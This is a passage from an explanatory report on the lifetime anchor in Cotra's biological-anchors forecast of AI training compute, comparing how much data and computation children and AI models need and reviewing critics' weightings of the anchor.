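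Models can also learn from text that other models wrote. This is called distillation, and it raises the same accounting problem as a human upbringing. If a small model trains on a large model's answers, the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large one. Comparing the small model's training compute with a child's 10^24 FLOP therefore leaves out the teacher's own learning on both sides.

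Writing the lessons can also take a lot of compute. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token performs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so it would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of lessons. That is twice the raw lifetime figure and about 40 times the school teacher's 5 × 10^22. But developers can reuse the same lessons for any number of models, so the compute per model may be small.

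### Culture among learning agents

Researchers have also tried to get AI agents to build up a culture of their own. Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, did this with reinforcement learning agents in simple tasks, such as memorising a sequence of digits, finding goals on a grid in the right order, and planning a short route between cities. Their test for success was:

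performance of generation G after T steps > performance of one agent after G × T steps

Both sides of the comparison get the same amount of experience. On the left, G agents learn one after another for T steps each, and each agent can watch one from the previous generation. On the right, a single agent learns for all G × T steps.

In one version, each new agent started with random parameters and trained in the same environment as the best agent of the previous generation. It saw that agent less and less during training, so it had to learn to act alone. On the digit task, agents with one previous generation to learn from outperformed a single agent trained for the length of five generations. On the grid task, the series of agents outperformed a single agent trained for the length of four generations.

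Part of the gain probably came from starting afresh. A lone agent tends to settle too early on what it learned first. Cook and colleagues found that resetting some of its network's layers also helped, and that combining resets with learning from predecessors worked better than either alone.

In another version, agents first learned how to learn from others by watching a demonstrator that could see the solution but made deliberate errors. They didn't learn to copy at all if the demonstrator was very inaccurate, but if it was too accurate, they relied on copying and explored too little to improve on what they saw.

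The tasks were tiny, and the researchers picked the best agent in each generation for the next one to watch, which nobody does for human culture. Still, the results suggest that many generations of short-lived agents can discover more than one long-lived agent with the same amount of experience, so the computation of a single learner may be a poor guide to how much computation discovery takes.

In a later study, *Language and Experience* (2025), agents used language to pass on what they had learned through ten generations in each of ten games. Performance improved in every game that they hadn't already mastered in the first generation, though in two games later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one of those two, a single wrong push could make a level impossible, so agents failed even when they knew the rules. Progress was steadier in games whose workings were easy to put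 into words, as one would expect if text conveys rules better than skill.

Capable agents that share a world don't always develop a culture. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes societies of language-model agents that sometimes built institutions and improved on each other's creations, and sometimes collapsed. The outcome depended on environmental pressures, the limits on each agent and whether the agents left lasting artefacts for others to use. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong models developed new languages, and weaker models could learn some of them but couldn't have invented them. Learning took less ability than invention, as it did for the chimpanzees who learned a skill they had failed to invent.

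This difference matters when a model has to go beyond what people know. Cotra imagines one transformative model as an automated scientist, which would have to master new research with little human help because people couldn't keep up with it. With no written record to inherit, it would have to use compute to make the discoveries itself. If 1,000 such scientists, each running at 10^15 FLOP/s, worked on a problem for ten years' worth of human time, they would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 300 times the raw lifetime figure. That compute would go to running trained models, so it doesn't belong in an estimate of training compute unless developers use the discoveries to train the next model.

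## Comparing how much data children and AI models need

A child hears up to 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions. The lifetime anchor is an estimate of computation, so it doesn't measure this gap in data, which people often take as proof that machines learn far less efficiently than brains.

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given ability, and compute efficiency measures how little computation it needs. A learner can often get by with less data if it uses more computation. For example, it can go over the same examples many times, use a larger network that does more arithmetic on each one, or practise in imagination between real attempts.

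GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, about 1,500 times as many as a person encounters while growing up, but its training took only about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about a third of the raw lifetime figure. At Cotra's rate, a brain performs 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18. That is about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for each token the person encounters, nearly 3,000 times GPT-3's roughly 10^12 FLOP per token. Most of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and everything else a person does, so this figure doesn't measure the computation needed to learn a word. Still, people may need few examples partly because their brains do so much computation on each one.

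### Word and token counts

The figure of 100 million words comes from recordings of children's surroundings, which suggest that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) multiplies this by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, then rounds up to 100 million. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and estimates a total of 200 million tokens by adulthood.

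| Learner | Language data | Multiple of a person's 200 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Child of 12 | Up to 100 million words | 0.5 |
| BERT (2018) | Over 3 billion words | Over 15 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 300 billion tokens | 1,500 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion tokens | 200,000 |
| Frontier models, by Patel's estimate | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens | About 50,000 to a million |

Cotra's figure for GPT-3 was only 100 lifetimes because she assumed a person reading nonstop for 32 years. Patel's count is closer to what people really do.

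The largest ratios are partly due to the breadth of the models' training data. A frontier model is trained on text in dozens of languages about subjects such as law, chemistry and programming, which is more than any one person learns. A model with only one person's knowledge might need much less text, but breadth alone seems unlikely to explain a factor of 200,000.

### Adding sight and sound

Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Whether this closes the gap depends on how one counts it.

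Samuel Knoche counts it in bits in a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. The retina of one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Knoche adds 20% for the other eye, which sees nearly the same scene, and assumes 200 million waking seconds by age 12:

1.2 × 10^7 bits per second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of real information each, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, a 12-year-old has taken in 15 times as much data as a large language model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in 2024 but used a much higher rate for the optic nerve. Under his assumptions, the child would have taken in 170 times as much data as the model.

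Patel counts in tokens instead and gets tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, far fewer than a frontier model is trained on. The two counts differ so much because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the differences between brains and neural networks, gives the example of a person looking at a screen, whose view hardly changes from one second to the next. Image models can represent a picture with a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. At one picture a second and 250 tokens per picture, 12 years of sight come to 50 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range.

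Blind people provide a more direct test. Byrnes, commenting on Knoche's essay, estimated that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, though he hadn't checked the figure. People born blind are not far less capable than sighted people, as they should be if visual data were the main source of human intelligence. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) note in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although sight seems to make it faster. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people but have the same general intelligence.

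This evidence rules out the simplest version of the sensory argument, that the quantity of visual data makes up for the shortage of words. It doesn't show that children could learn from words alone, because blind children still handle objects, move through rooms and hear where sounds come from, and deaf children can see. Few people have lacked both senses from birth. Helen Keller, the best-known deafblind person, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. Access to language may matter more than the amount of sensory data, since the Nicaraguan adults who had only homesign could see but struggled with exact numbers.

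### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have trained language models on child-sized amounts of text. One track allows 100 million words and another allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first two editions, entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked. The organisers now limit the total number of words seen in training, including repeats, to ten times the track's word limit.

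They don't limit computation. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, give as one reason that entries probably don't use more of it than a child's brain does. A rough calculation suggests that they use vastly less. One of the organisers' own models for the 2025 edition had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make a guess and four to work out the corrections:

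6 × (1.2 × 10^8 parameters) × (1.6 × 10^9 tokens) ≈ 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

At Cotra's rate, a brain performs that much computation in 20 minutes. BabyLM's models therefore get as many words as a child but far less computation, so a poor result doesn't show that a learner with a child's amount of both would fail.

The results on grammar have been surprisingly good. The main test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether the model gives the correct one a higher probability. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, chose correctly 86.1% of the time after training on 100 million words, 2.5 percentage points below people. A version trained on 10 million words scored 81.2%. In the first edition, the best entries beat Llama 2, which was trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's own tests.

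Models trained on so little text know little about the world. EWoK tests elementary facts about objects, people and space with two-choice questions, so guessing gives 50%. Hu and colleagues report a best score of 58.4% in 2024. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that led the 100-million-word track with 59.54%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the text may not contain the facts that EWoK tests, or that current networks may learn grammar more readily than relationships between concepts. A child could learn many of those facts by dropping a cup or pushing a door.

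Even the models' grammar is weaker than their scores suggest. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) found no test on which models trained on 100 million words or fewer consistently matched people. On rarer constructions, such as turning a complicated statement into a question, GPT-2 models did barely better than chance. Training on more text, up to the 100-million-word limit, didn't help much with the constructions that models did badly on. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words of speech, and they hear that speech only once.

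Bazin and colleagues also found that speech addressed to children made no consistent difference, and in some comparisons models learned as much from Wikipedia. Either this speech contains nothing especially useful for learning grammar, or children benefit from it in ways that language models can't, perhaps because they know who is speaking and what that person is looking at.

The BabyLM Challenge has also shown that computation can partly substitute for data. In 2024, entries trained with more FLOP scored higher on the same word budget, and the winners tended to make many passes over the text. After the organisers capped the number of passes in 2025, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found a positive relationship between FLOP and scores only in the track where models learned from a teacher model. Much of the earlier benefit of more computation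 may therefore have come from the extra passes.

The models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Large language models can often do this, which makes them look like fast learners. Charpentier and colleagues could not get it to work reliably at BabyLM scale, and they cite research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. People can learn from a few examples after exposure to far less language.

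In the 2026 edition, an AI system did the research behind the leading 10-million-word entry. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system, Qiushi Engine, developed at Zhejiang University, read the literature, designed methods and ran experiments. On 8 September its model had the highest overall score on the public leaderboard, 42.25, against 41.80 for the best model from another team. The score is an average of nine different measures, not a percentage of English understood. The ten models that the paper compares scored between 36% and 41% on a test of physical common sense where guessing gives 37.5%.

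### Learning from children's own recordings

BabyLM text is a mixture of film subtitles, children's books, simple encyclopedia articles and conversation, and no child has heard it. Other researchers use recordings from cameras that children wear on their heads.

In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was between six and 25 months old. The network learned to match each frame with what people were saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it picked the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists this among several narrow tests in which neural networks seem to need no more data than animals or people. Another test compared the vision of chicks raised in virtual reality with that of a transformer, the type of network behind most language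 models.

Sixty-one hours is a tiny part of a child's experience, so the result shows that networks can learn some word meanings from very little data. But the network received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and the test covered only 22 kinds of object. The study also doesn't explain how children learn grammar or begin to speak.

*Baby Scale* (2026) compares language models trained on the speech that individual children heard, using recordings from the BabyView collection. The probabilities those models assigned to words were related to how the children's own language developed, so the models were picking up something that matters to real learners. A follow-up, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), mostly holds the model and training method fixed and varies the input. Researchers can use studies like these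 to identify what makes some data more useful than other data of the same size, but not to determine how much of the gap between children and models would remain if a model had the best possible child-sized dataset and a better way of learning.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn more from each new stretch of speech as they grow older. Language models show constant proportional returns, so each further gain requires multiplying the data again. If children get better at learning while models don't, comparing only the total data each receives misses part of the difference. The study offers this as a possible explanation for the gap in how much data they need, but leaves open whether the acceleration comes from the maturing brain, knowledge of other words, or something else.

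### Learning video games in two hours

Some programs already match people's sample efficiency at video games. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trained for the equivalent of two hours on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average score across the games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

EfficientZero V2 uses model-based reinforcement learning, which means it plans with a learned model of the game. Before each move, it samples several possible actions and simulates what would follow, spending most of its computation on the promising actions. It also revisits old experience with its improved model to learn more from it. Both processes require extra computation for each frame of real play.

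EfficientZero V2 beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games, and a few enormous wins raised its mean score. In Private Eye, a detective game in which points are rare, it scored 100 and the human player scored about 70,000. It does best in fast games with frequent rewards. People do better than EfficientZero V2 in games that require long exploration before scoring, probably in part because they can guess what the objects on the screen are for. The experiment that hid such cues from players suggests that these guesses help.

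The Dreamer programs go further with imagined practice. DreamerV3 (2023) was the first program to collect diamonds in the building game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Dreamer 4 (2025) collected them without playing the game during training. It learned a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and practised inside it. Earlier programs that learned from recordings had used 100 times as much data and performed worse. Dreamer 4 could also learn most of what actions do from 100 hours of recordings that included the players' key presses and mouse movements.

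Byrnes objects to counting only real experience. If a program plays 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones, he thinks the 40 million still matter for understanding how it learns. He adds that people who replay a memory or play chess in their heads mostly stop paying attention to their senses, so their imagined practice takes up time they could have spent gathering new data. This is a good reason not to take EfficientZero's two hours as proof that it learns the way a person does. For the lifetime anchor, the imagined games simply count toward total computation.

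These programs don't show whether the method would work outside games. Atari games have few kinds of objects and fixed rules, and nobody has demonstrated a learned simulator of the wider world good enough to train a general AI system in.

### What the Chinchilla scaling law allows

Larger models learn more from each token, so humans may need less data than AI models because the brain is very large. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much less data a larger model would need.

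Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in 2022 after training more than 400 language models of different sizes. It predicts a model's loss, which is its average error in guessing the next token:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

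Suppose that a developer has already chosen the sizes of N and D that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so at the best choice a 1% increase in N reduces the loss by exactly as much as a 1% increase in D. That requires

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

and so the parameter term is b/a, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all. Its data term could then grow to 1.82 times its previous size without changing the total loss. Because the data term depends on D to the power of 0.28, the amount of data could fall by a factor of

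(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel gives this limit as roughly 10. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants in 2024, and theirs give about 7.

A realistic increase in size saves less data. If a developer made a model 20 times larger, to match Patel's figure for the brain, it would reach the same loss with about 4.5 times less data. The training run would use about 4.4 times as much computation, since each token would require 20 times as much. According to the law, developers can improve sample efficiency by making models larger, but the computation required rises steeply and the data savings soon level off.

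Rereading would also help, since up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as four times as much new text. If that saving multiplied with the factor of 8.5 from unlimited model size, the two would reduce the data needed by a factor of 34, compared with a gap of 50,000 or more. An infinitely large model that read a person's 200 million tokens once would do only as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.7 billion tokens, about half as much text as BERT had in 2018.

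Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law to one family of networks that mostly read each text once, and the calculation extrapolates from their largest model to an infinitely large one. The law also predicts loss, which is the wrong measure for comparing models with people. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seems to predict the next token better than people do, though it is much worse at almost everything else people use language for. No amount of data would bring a child to a frontier model's loss. The calculation shows that making today's models bigger won't give them human sample efficiency, but it doesn't apply to learners that work differently.

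### Patel and Knoche on the data gap

Patel thinks the Chinchilla calculation suggests that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". Patel argues that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, and that neither size, senses nor evolution can explain the difference. Patel also doubts that AI developers have made much progress in sample efficiency over the past few years, and thinks they have mainly collected more and better data.

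Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons. A teenager learning to drive already has years of other experience, while a network may start with random parameters. A language model has to work out from text what a zebra is, but a child who hears the word while looking at one already knows about animals and stripes. Once a model has good internal representations, it can learn quickly too, and can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading the instructions once.

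Knoche also argues that developers have had little reason to save data, because new text has been cheaper than the effort of getting more out of old text. Methods for doing that already exist:

- Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple grid simulations before it read any language. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster, and did better than a network that had started with ten times as many tokens of web text.
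- Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those in its training set. Adding these to the training data gave up to 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

The first method saves both data and computation, while the second saves data but takes extra computation to write the new documents. Knoche expects using more computation to save data to become the usual pattern as developers run out of easy improvements. Learned simulators and planning would add even more computation for each real example.

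The two disagree most clearly about driving. Patel says that even counting all 16 years of a teenager's physical experience, self-driving companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Knoche replies that the network has to fit in the car. A Tesla computer with 16 gigabytes of memory has room for about 32 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses. This reply is compatible with Patel's calculation because, under the Chinchilla law, making a model larger than the ideal size saves only a limited amount of data, but making it smaller can increase the data needed without limit, and a model below a certain size can't reach the target with any amount of data.

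Knoche's account works less well for language. The evidence from blind people suggests that vision probably doesn't supply most of what a child brings to learning words. The BabyLM results also show that current methods don't produce a child's abilities from the amount of text a child gets, though the models were trained with very little computation, and more might improve the results. And although a trained model can learn quickly from its prompt, developers still need large amounts of expert material to teach it new professional skills. The language evidence better supports Patel's conclusion that people learn in a different way. But the factor of a million overstates the difference, because it is based on everything a frontier model reads, and matching what one person can do wouldn't require all of it.

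Neither position implies that human-level learning needs little computation just because it needs little data. If Knoche is right, closing the gap would require larger models, more imagined practice and more rereading, all of which increase the training compute for each real example. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be a huge language model that needs less data because of its size, but he rejects the idea because brains plan, keep learning throughout life and have circuits unlike those of current networks. He bases his own low estimate of the computation AI needs mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain performs, so it doesn't depend much on this dispute.

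Patel and Knoche agree that AI could transform many kinds of work without learning as efficiently as people. A developer can pay once to train a model on every public program on the internet and spread the cost over billions of uses, whereas a person who needed to read that much before writing a program would never be worth training. Knoche thinks rapid automation would be possible even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people.

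## Deciding how much weight the estimate deserves

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor about 5% of the weight, the smallest share among her six hypotheses. One of her reasons was the gap in data between people and machines. She also thought that if training were so cheap in 2020, some company would probably have done it already.

### What a weight of 5% means

The weight Cotra gave each hypothesis is her probability that the least computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods falls roughly where that hypothesis predicts.

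Cotra worked down from the possibilities that required the most computation. She gave a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution performed would not be enough. She then gave an 80% chance that the long-horizon neural network hypothesis, or one requiring less computation, would work, which left 10% for the evolution anchor. She divided the 80% by judgement: 30% for medium horizons, 20% for short ones, 15% for long ones, 10% for the genome anchor and 5% for the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* instead lists 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, but its figure for the lifetime anchor is the same.

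The lifetime hypothesis counts as right if the amount of computation needed falls squarely within its range, even if the training looks nothing like a childhood. Its range overlaps with those of the other hypotheses and has a long upper tail. After Cotra removes the lowest values, the median is 10^28 FLOP, so the lifetime hypothesis adds only about 2.5 percentage points to her overall probability that 10^28 FLOP would have been enough in 2020.

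David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to averaging hypotheses that contradict one another. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* describes the anchors as several uncertain measurements of the same quantity. The standard way to combine such measurements is to multiply their probability distributions and rescale the result. Averaging a bell curve centred on 10^28 FLOP with an equally wide one centred on 10^41 would keep both peaks, while multiplying them would give a single curve centred on about 3 × 10^34, a value that was unlikely under either original curve.

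Readers replied that Cotra's anchors are rival hypotheses, so their probability distributions shouldn't be multiplied. Multiplying makes sense for readings from two thermometers in the same room, because both are evidence about one temperature, but not for accounts of the world that can't both be true. This seems right as a defence of the 5% weight, which is the chance that the lifetime anchor is correct.

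Roodman preferred a single model with two levels of training. One level is training a single network, which corresponds to an animal growing up, and the other is searching for a good design, which corresponds to evolution. In that model, the lifetime figure is the compute needed for one trial, and the total also depends on how many trials researchers need.

### Two ways the hypothesis could be true

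Cotra thought the most plausible way was for a transformative model to be far smaller than she expected. It might use 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, with a similar number of parameters, where her central estimate was 10^16 FLOP. It would also have to learn from tasks that take only 1 to 10 seconds to judge. If the larger of these models needed one data point per parameter, which is close to GPT-3's ratio, its training would take:

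(10^12 FLOP per second) × (1 to 10 seconds per data point) × (10^12 data points) = 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP

That is between one and ten times the raw lifetime figure. But GPT-3 also used about 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, so a model no bigger than GPT-3 would have to be able to transform the economy.

Cotra called the small size "quite unlikely". The model would run on a thousandth of the brain's computation or less, so its design would have to be far more efficient than the one natural selection produced. She saw no strong reason to expect this, and human inventions in other fields usually compare badly with their natural counterparts.

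She also thought it somewhat unlikely that training on short tasks would be enough. A transformative model may need abilities such as mastering a new skill over several months, and evolution selected for those abilities over whole lifetimes. Developers might find ways to train them with quicker feedback, but she wasn't sure they would work. The small-model route needs both conditions, so it is less likely than either one alone.

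The other possibility was a large model, with perhaps 10^15 parameters, that learned some transformative task about as efficiently as a baby. If its data needs grew from GPT-3's at the rate Cotra assumed, it would need about 3 × 10^14 data points. Even if each data point lasted only one second, that would be 300,000 times the length of a human upbringing. Within two to five years, researchers would have had to find a way to train the model on far less data than the trend predicted, perhaps by building in a baby's intuitions about physics, other people and language. Cotra knew of no plausible way to do this so quickly. She also saw no reason to think transformative tasks would need less data than the trend suggested.

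### Why companies had not already done it

Cotra's other main argument relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what investors know, so very large and obvious profits don't stay unclaimed for long. Before Cotra adjusted it, the lifetime hypothesis implied a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have paid for a transformative model, and a substantial chance that even AlphaStar's $1 million would have been enough. Many companies could have afforded that, but none had built such a model. Either the lifetime hypothesis was wrong, or AI companies and everything they needed for research were wildly underpriced.

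Cotra added that technology usually improves without sudden jumps. If the hypothesis were true, AI's contribution to the economy could go from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions very quickly, and economic growth would jump from about 3% a year to 30%. She accepted that markets are sometimes inefficient and progress sometimes sudden, but she would still have expected AI to be earning much more by 2020 if it were so close to transforming the economy.

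These arguments rely on much the same observation, that AI was not yet very profitable, so they shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. They also depend on companies having had good reason to believe a large run would work. A company with $1 billion won't spend it on training if its researchers expect the attempt to fail or don't know what to train. AlphaStar's designers built it to play StarCraft, so its lack of economic impact is weak evidence of what the same computation could have achieved on a better-chosen task.

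Cotra's question also allowed researchers two to five years to work out the design, and a company could have had enough money in 2020 without having done that work. The absence of transformative AI is therefore good evidence that no easy and obvious method would have worked at AlphaStar's scale, but weaker evidence against a method that needed several more years of design.

### The rule for removing low values

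The economic argument is the basis for the cut that raised the lifetime median to 10^28 FLOP, and Cotra applied the same rule to all the hypotheses. Between 10^23 FLOP, where she kept nothing, and 10^27, where she kept everything, the share rises in a straight line with the order of magnitude:

share kept = (log₁₀ C − 23) ÷ 4

where C is the training requirement in FLOP. The costs below use her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

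| Training requirement | Cost in 2020 | Share of probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | None |
| 10^24 FLOP | $10 million | One quarter |
| 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | One half |
| 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion | Three quarters |
| 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion | All |

The slope reflects how many companies would have risked the money at each level. Plenty could have risked $10 million on a promising idea, so it is informative that none had succeeded, but very few would have risked $10 billion, so Cotra learns almost nothing from the lack of a transformative model at that price. The endpoints are still a matter of judgement. A requirement of 10^24 FLOP, which would mean that machines learned exactly as efficiently as brains, keeps only a quarter of its original probability.

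The lifetime distribution lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon one about 10%, and each of the others less than 5%. Cotra rescaled the distributions, then also took these losses into account when she chose the weights. This doesn't count the evidence twice. If a hypothesis gave a high probability to something that didn't happen, the remaining possibilities become more likely under that hypothesis, and the hypothesis itself becomes less likely.

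Cotra later describes the loss as "almost a factor of ~2", which doesn't match 30%. A 30% loss divides a hypothesis's probability by about 1.4 (1 ÷ 0.7), while dividing it by 2 would take a 50% loss.

The difference affects how much of her scepticism comes from the economic argument. If the other hypotheses lost nothing, a weight of 5% after a 30% loss implies a weight of about 7% before it:

(0.07 × 0.7) ÷ (0.07 × 0.7 + 0.93) ≈ 0.05

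With a 50% loss, the earlier weight would have been about 9.5%. Cotra doesn't state an earlier weight, and her 5% is a rounded judgement. But on either reading, she would have given the lifetime hypothesis less than 10% before applying the economic argument. Most of her scepticism must therefore come from her doubts about model size, feedback and data.

The rule also lowers the share of the lifetime hypothesis's probability that lies below 10^27 FLOP from half to 20 ÷ 70, or about 29%. With a weight of 5%, the hypothesis then adds only 1.4 percentage points to the overall probability that 10^27 FLOP would have been enough.

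### Byrnes's reply to the economic argument

Byrnes expects a brain-like learning algorithm to need less computation than a brain. He answers the economic argument by pointing out that companies can't use an algorithm nobody has discovered. Their failure to build transformative AI for $10 million would therefore be unsurprising even if the algorithm needed very little computation.

If Byrnes is right, Cotra's rule could badly mislead anyone who used it to forecast later decades, because it gives almost no probability to a requirement below 10^23 FLOP, where a very efficient undiscovered algorithm might fall. But his reply gives little reason to raise her 5%, because that figure is for the methods of 2020 plus a few years of design work. His algorithm would count only if researchers could have found it in that time, and he doesn't argue that they could.

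Byrnes also has a partial answer to the argument from continuity. Neural networks took about seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2 in 2019, as engineers built better software and chips and trained more people. He guesses that a new kind of algorithm would need three to six years to make similar progress, because some of that work would carry over. Progress would still be very fast by historical standards, but the economy would not have to change suddenly.

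### Kokotajlo's argument for about 25%

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was puzzled that Cotra gave the lifetime anchor so little weight even after she had raised its median a thousandfold. If the increase already accounted for machine learning's inefficiency, that inefficiency seemed to him a poor reason to reject the anchor as well.

Cotra's reasons overlap here, but not completely, because her data trend implies a gap much larger than a factor of 1,000 for a brain-sized model.

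Kokotajlo compared the 5% weight Cotra gave the lifetime anchor with the result of a deliberately simple calculation. It treats 10^41 FLOP, the evolution figure, as a loose upper bound and spreads 85% of the probability evenly over every order of magnitude between the largest existing training runs and that bound. If the range starts at 10^24 FLOP, it covers 17 orders of magnitude, and each gets 5%. Kokotajlo gives the lifetime anchor five of these orders of magnitude, or about 25%.

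Cotra's economic argument can't explain most of the difference. If the five orders of magnitude are those from 10^24 to 10^29 FLOP, her rule would remove between an eighth and five eighths of the probability in each of the lowest three and none from the other two. After rescaling, the total probability across the five would fall only from 25% to about 20%.

The two percentages measure different things, though. Kokotajlo's is the probability that the requirement falls within a band, for whatever reason, while Cotra's is the probability she gives the lifetime hypothesis. Her short-horizon hypothesis also puts some probability in that band, so her total for the band is likely higher than the lifetime hypothesis alone would suggest.

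An even spread also leaves out what researchers know about how neural networks learn. It gives 10^26 FLOP the same chance as 10^36, although the data trend makes the higher figure more plausible for a brain-sized model trained with 2020 methods. Kokotajlo's calculation is a useful check on overconfidence. Anyone who departs from 25% by a factor of five needs strong evidence, and Cotra's case depends on whether trends from much smaller models are strong enough evidence.

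### Hobbhahn's 10% and 16%

Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, adjusted Cotra's model about two years after she wrote her report. He gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 10% in his best guess and 16% in an aggressive version.

| Hypothesis | Cotra | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Short-horizon neural network | 20% | 24% | 40% |
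| Medium-horizon neural network | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Long-horizon neural network | 15% | 17% | 10% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| None of these | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Much of the change in his best guess comes from the genome and evolution anchors, which he found implausible. He cut their combined weight by 16 percentage points and divided those points among the other four anchors. The lifetime anchor got five, so its weight rose partly because he doubted the genome and evolution anchors.

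Hobbhahn also has reasons that favour the lifetime anchor directly. People can take in only a limited amount of data, and they can't learn from many lives in parallel, whereas a neural network can learn from many copies running at once. He suspects that human brains are larger than they would otherwise need to be, to make up for this shortage of data. If so, a machine with plenty of data might need only a smaller model and less computation. This would make the small-model route more plausible, though it gives no reason to expect machines to learn from as little data as a baby does. He also thinks Cotra's rule removes too much probability from amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

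Hobbhahn's best guess is that enough computation becomes available around 2036, compared with Cotra's 2052. This difference can't show how much the anchor's weight matters, because he also changed several other inputs, including assuming smaller models and faster progress. Astral Codex Ten praises him for expecting faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but notes that he had two more years of data.

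The lifetime anchor's weight probably has little effect on the middle of the forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. The weight matters more for the chance of an early arrival. If Cotra's lifetime distribution is left unchanged, a 5% weight contributes 2.5 percentage points to the chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough, a 10% weight contributes 5 points, and a 16% weight contributes 8 points.

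### Cotra's 2022 update

Cotra's 2022 update gives no new weight for the lifetime anchor. It does, however, make small amounts of computation more likely for other reasons.

In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost any remote job, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. A model for one field could be smaller, could probably learn from tasks with quicker feedback, and might not need to master new skills as efficiently as people do. These changes make the small-model route more plausible.

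She also added an anchor for scaling up language models to around brain size. Her short-horizon hypothesis had assumed an average of about 32 subjective seconds per data point, compared with about one for a language model, so the new anchor needs about 32 times less computation if everything else is equal. Adding it moves part of her forecast closer to the lifetime range without assuming that machines learn like children.

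Her view of the large-model route hardly changed, because she had seen little evidence that machines could learn from as little data as people do. EfficientZero, the predecessor of EfficientZero V2, didn't persuade her. It took a couple of hours to learn how each Atari game worked, which she thought a person would understand in 15 to 60 seconds. She would have been more impressed by a model that did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person meets in a lifetime, or by one that could learn a new video game decently in a few hours after practising on several others.

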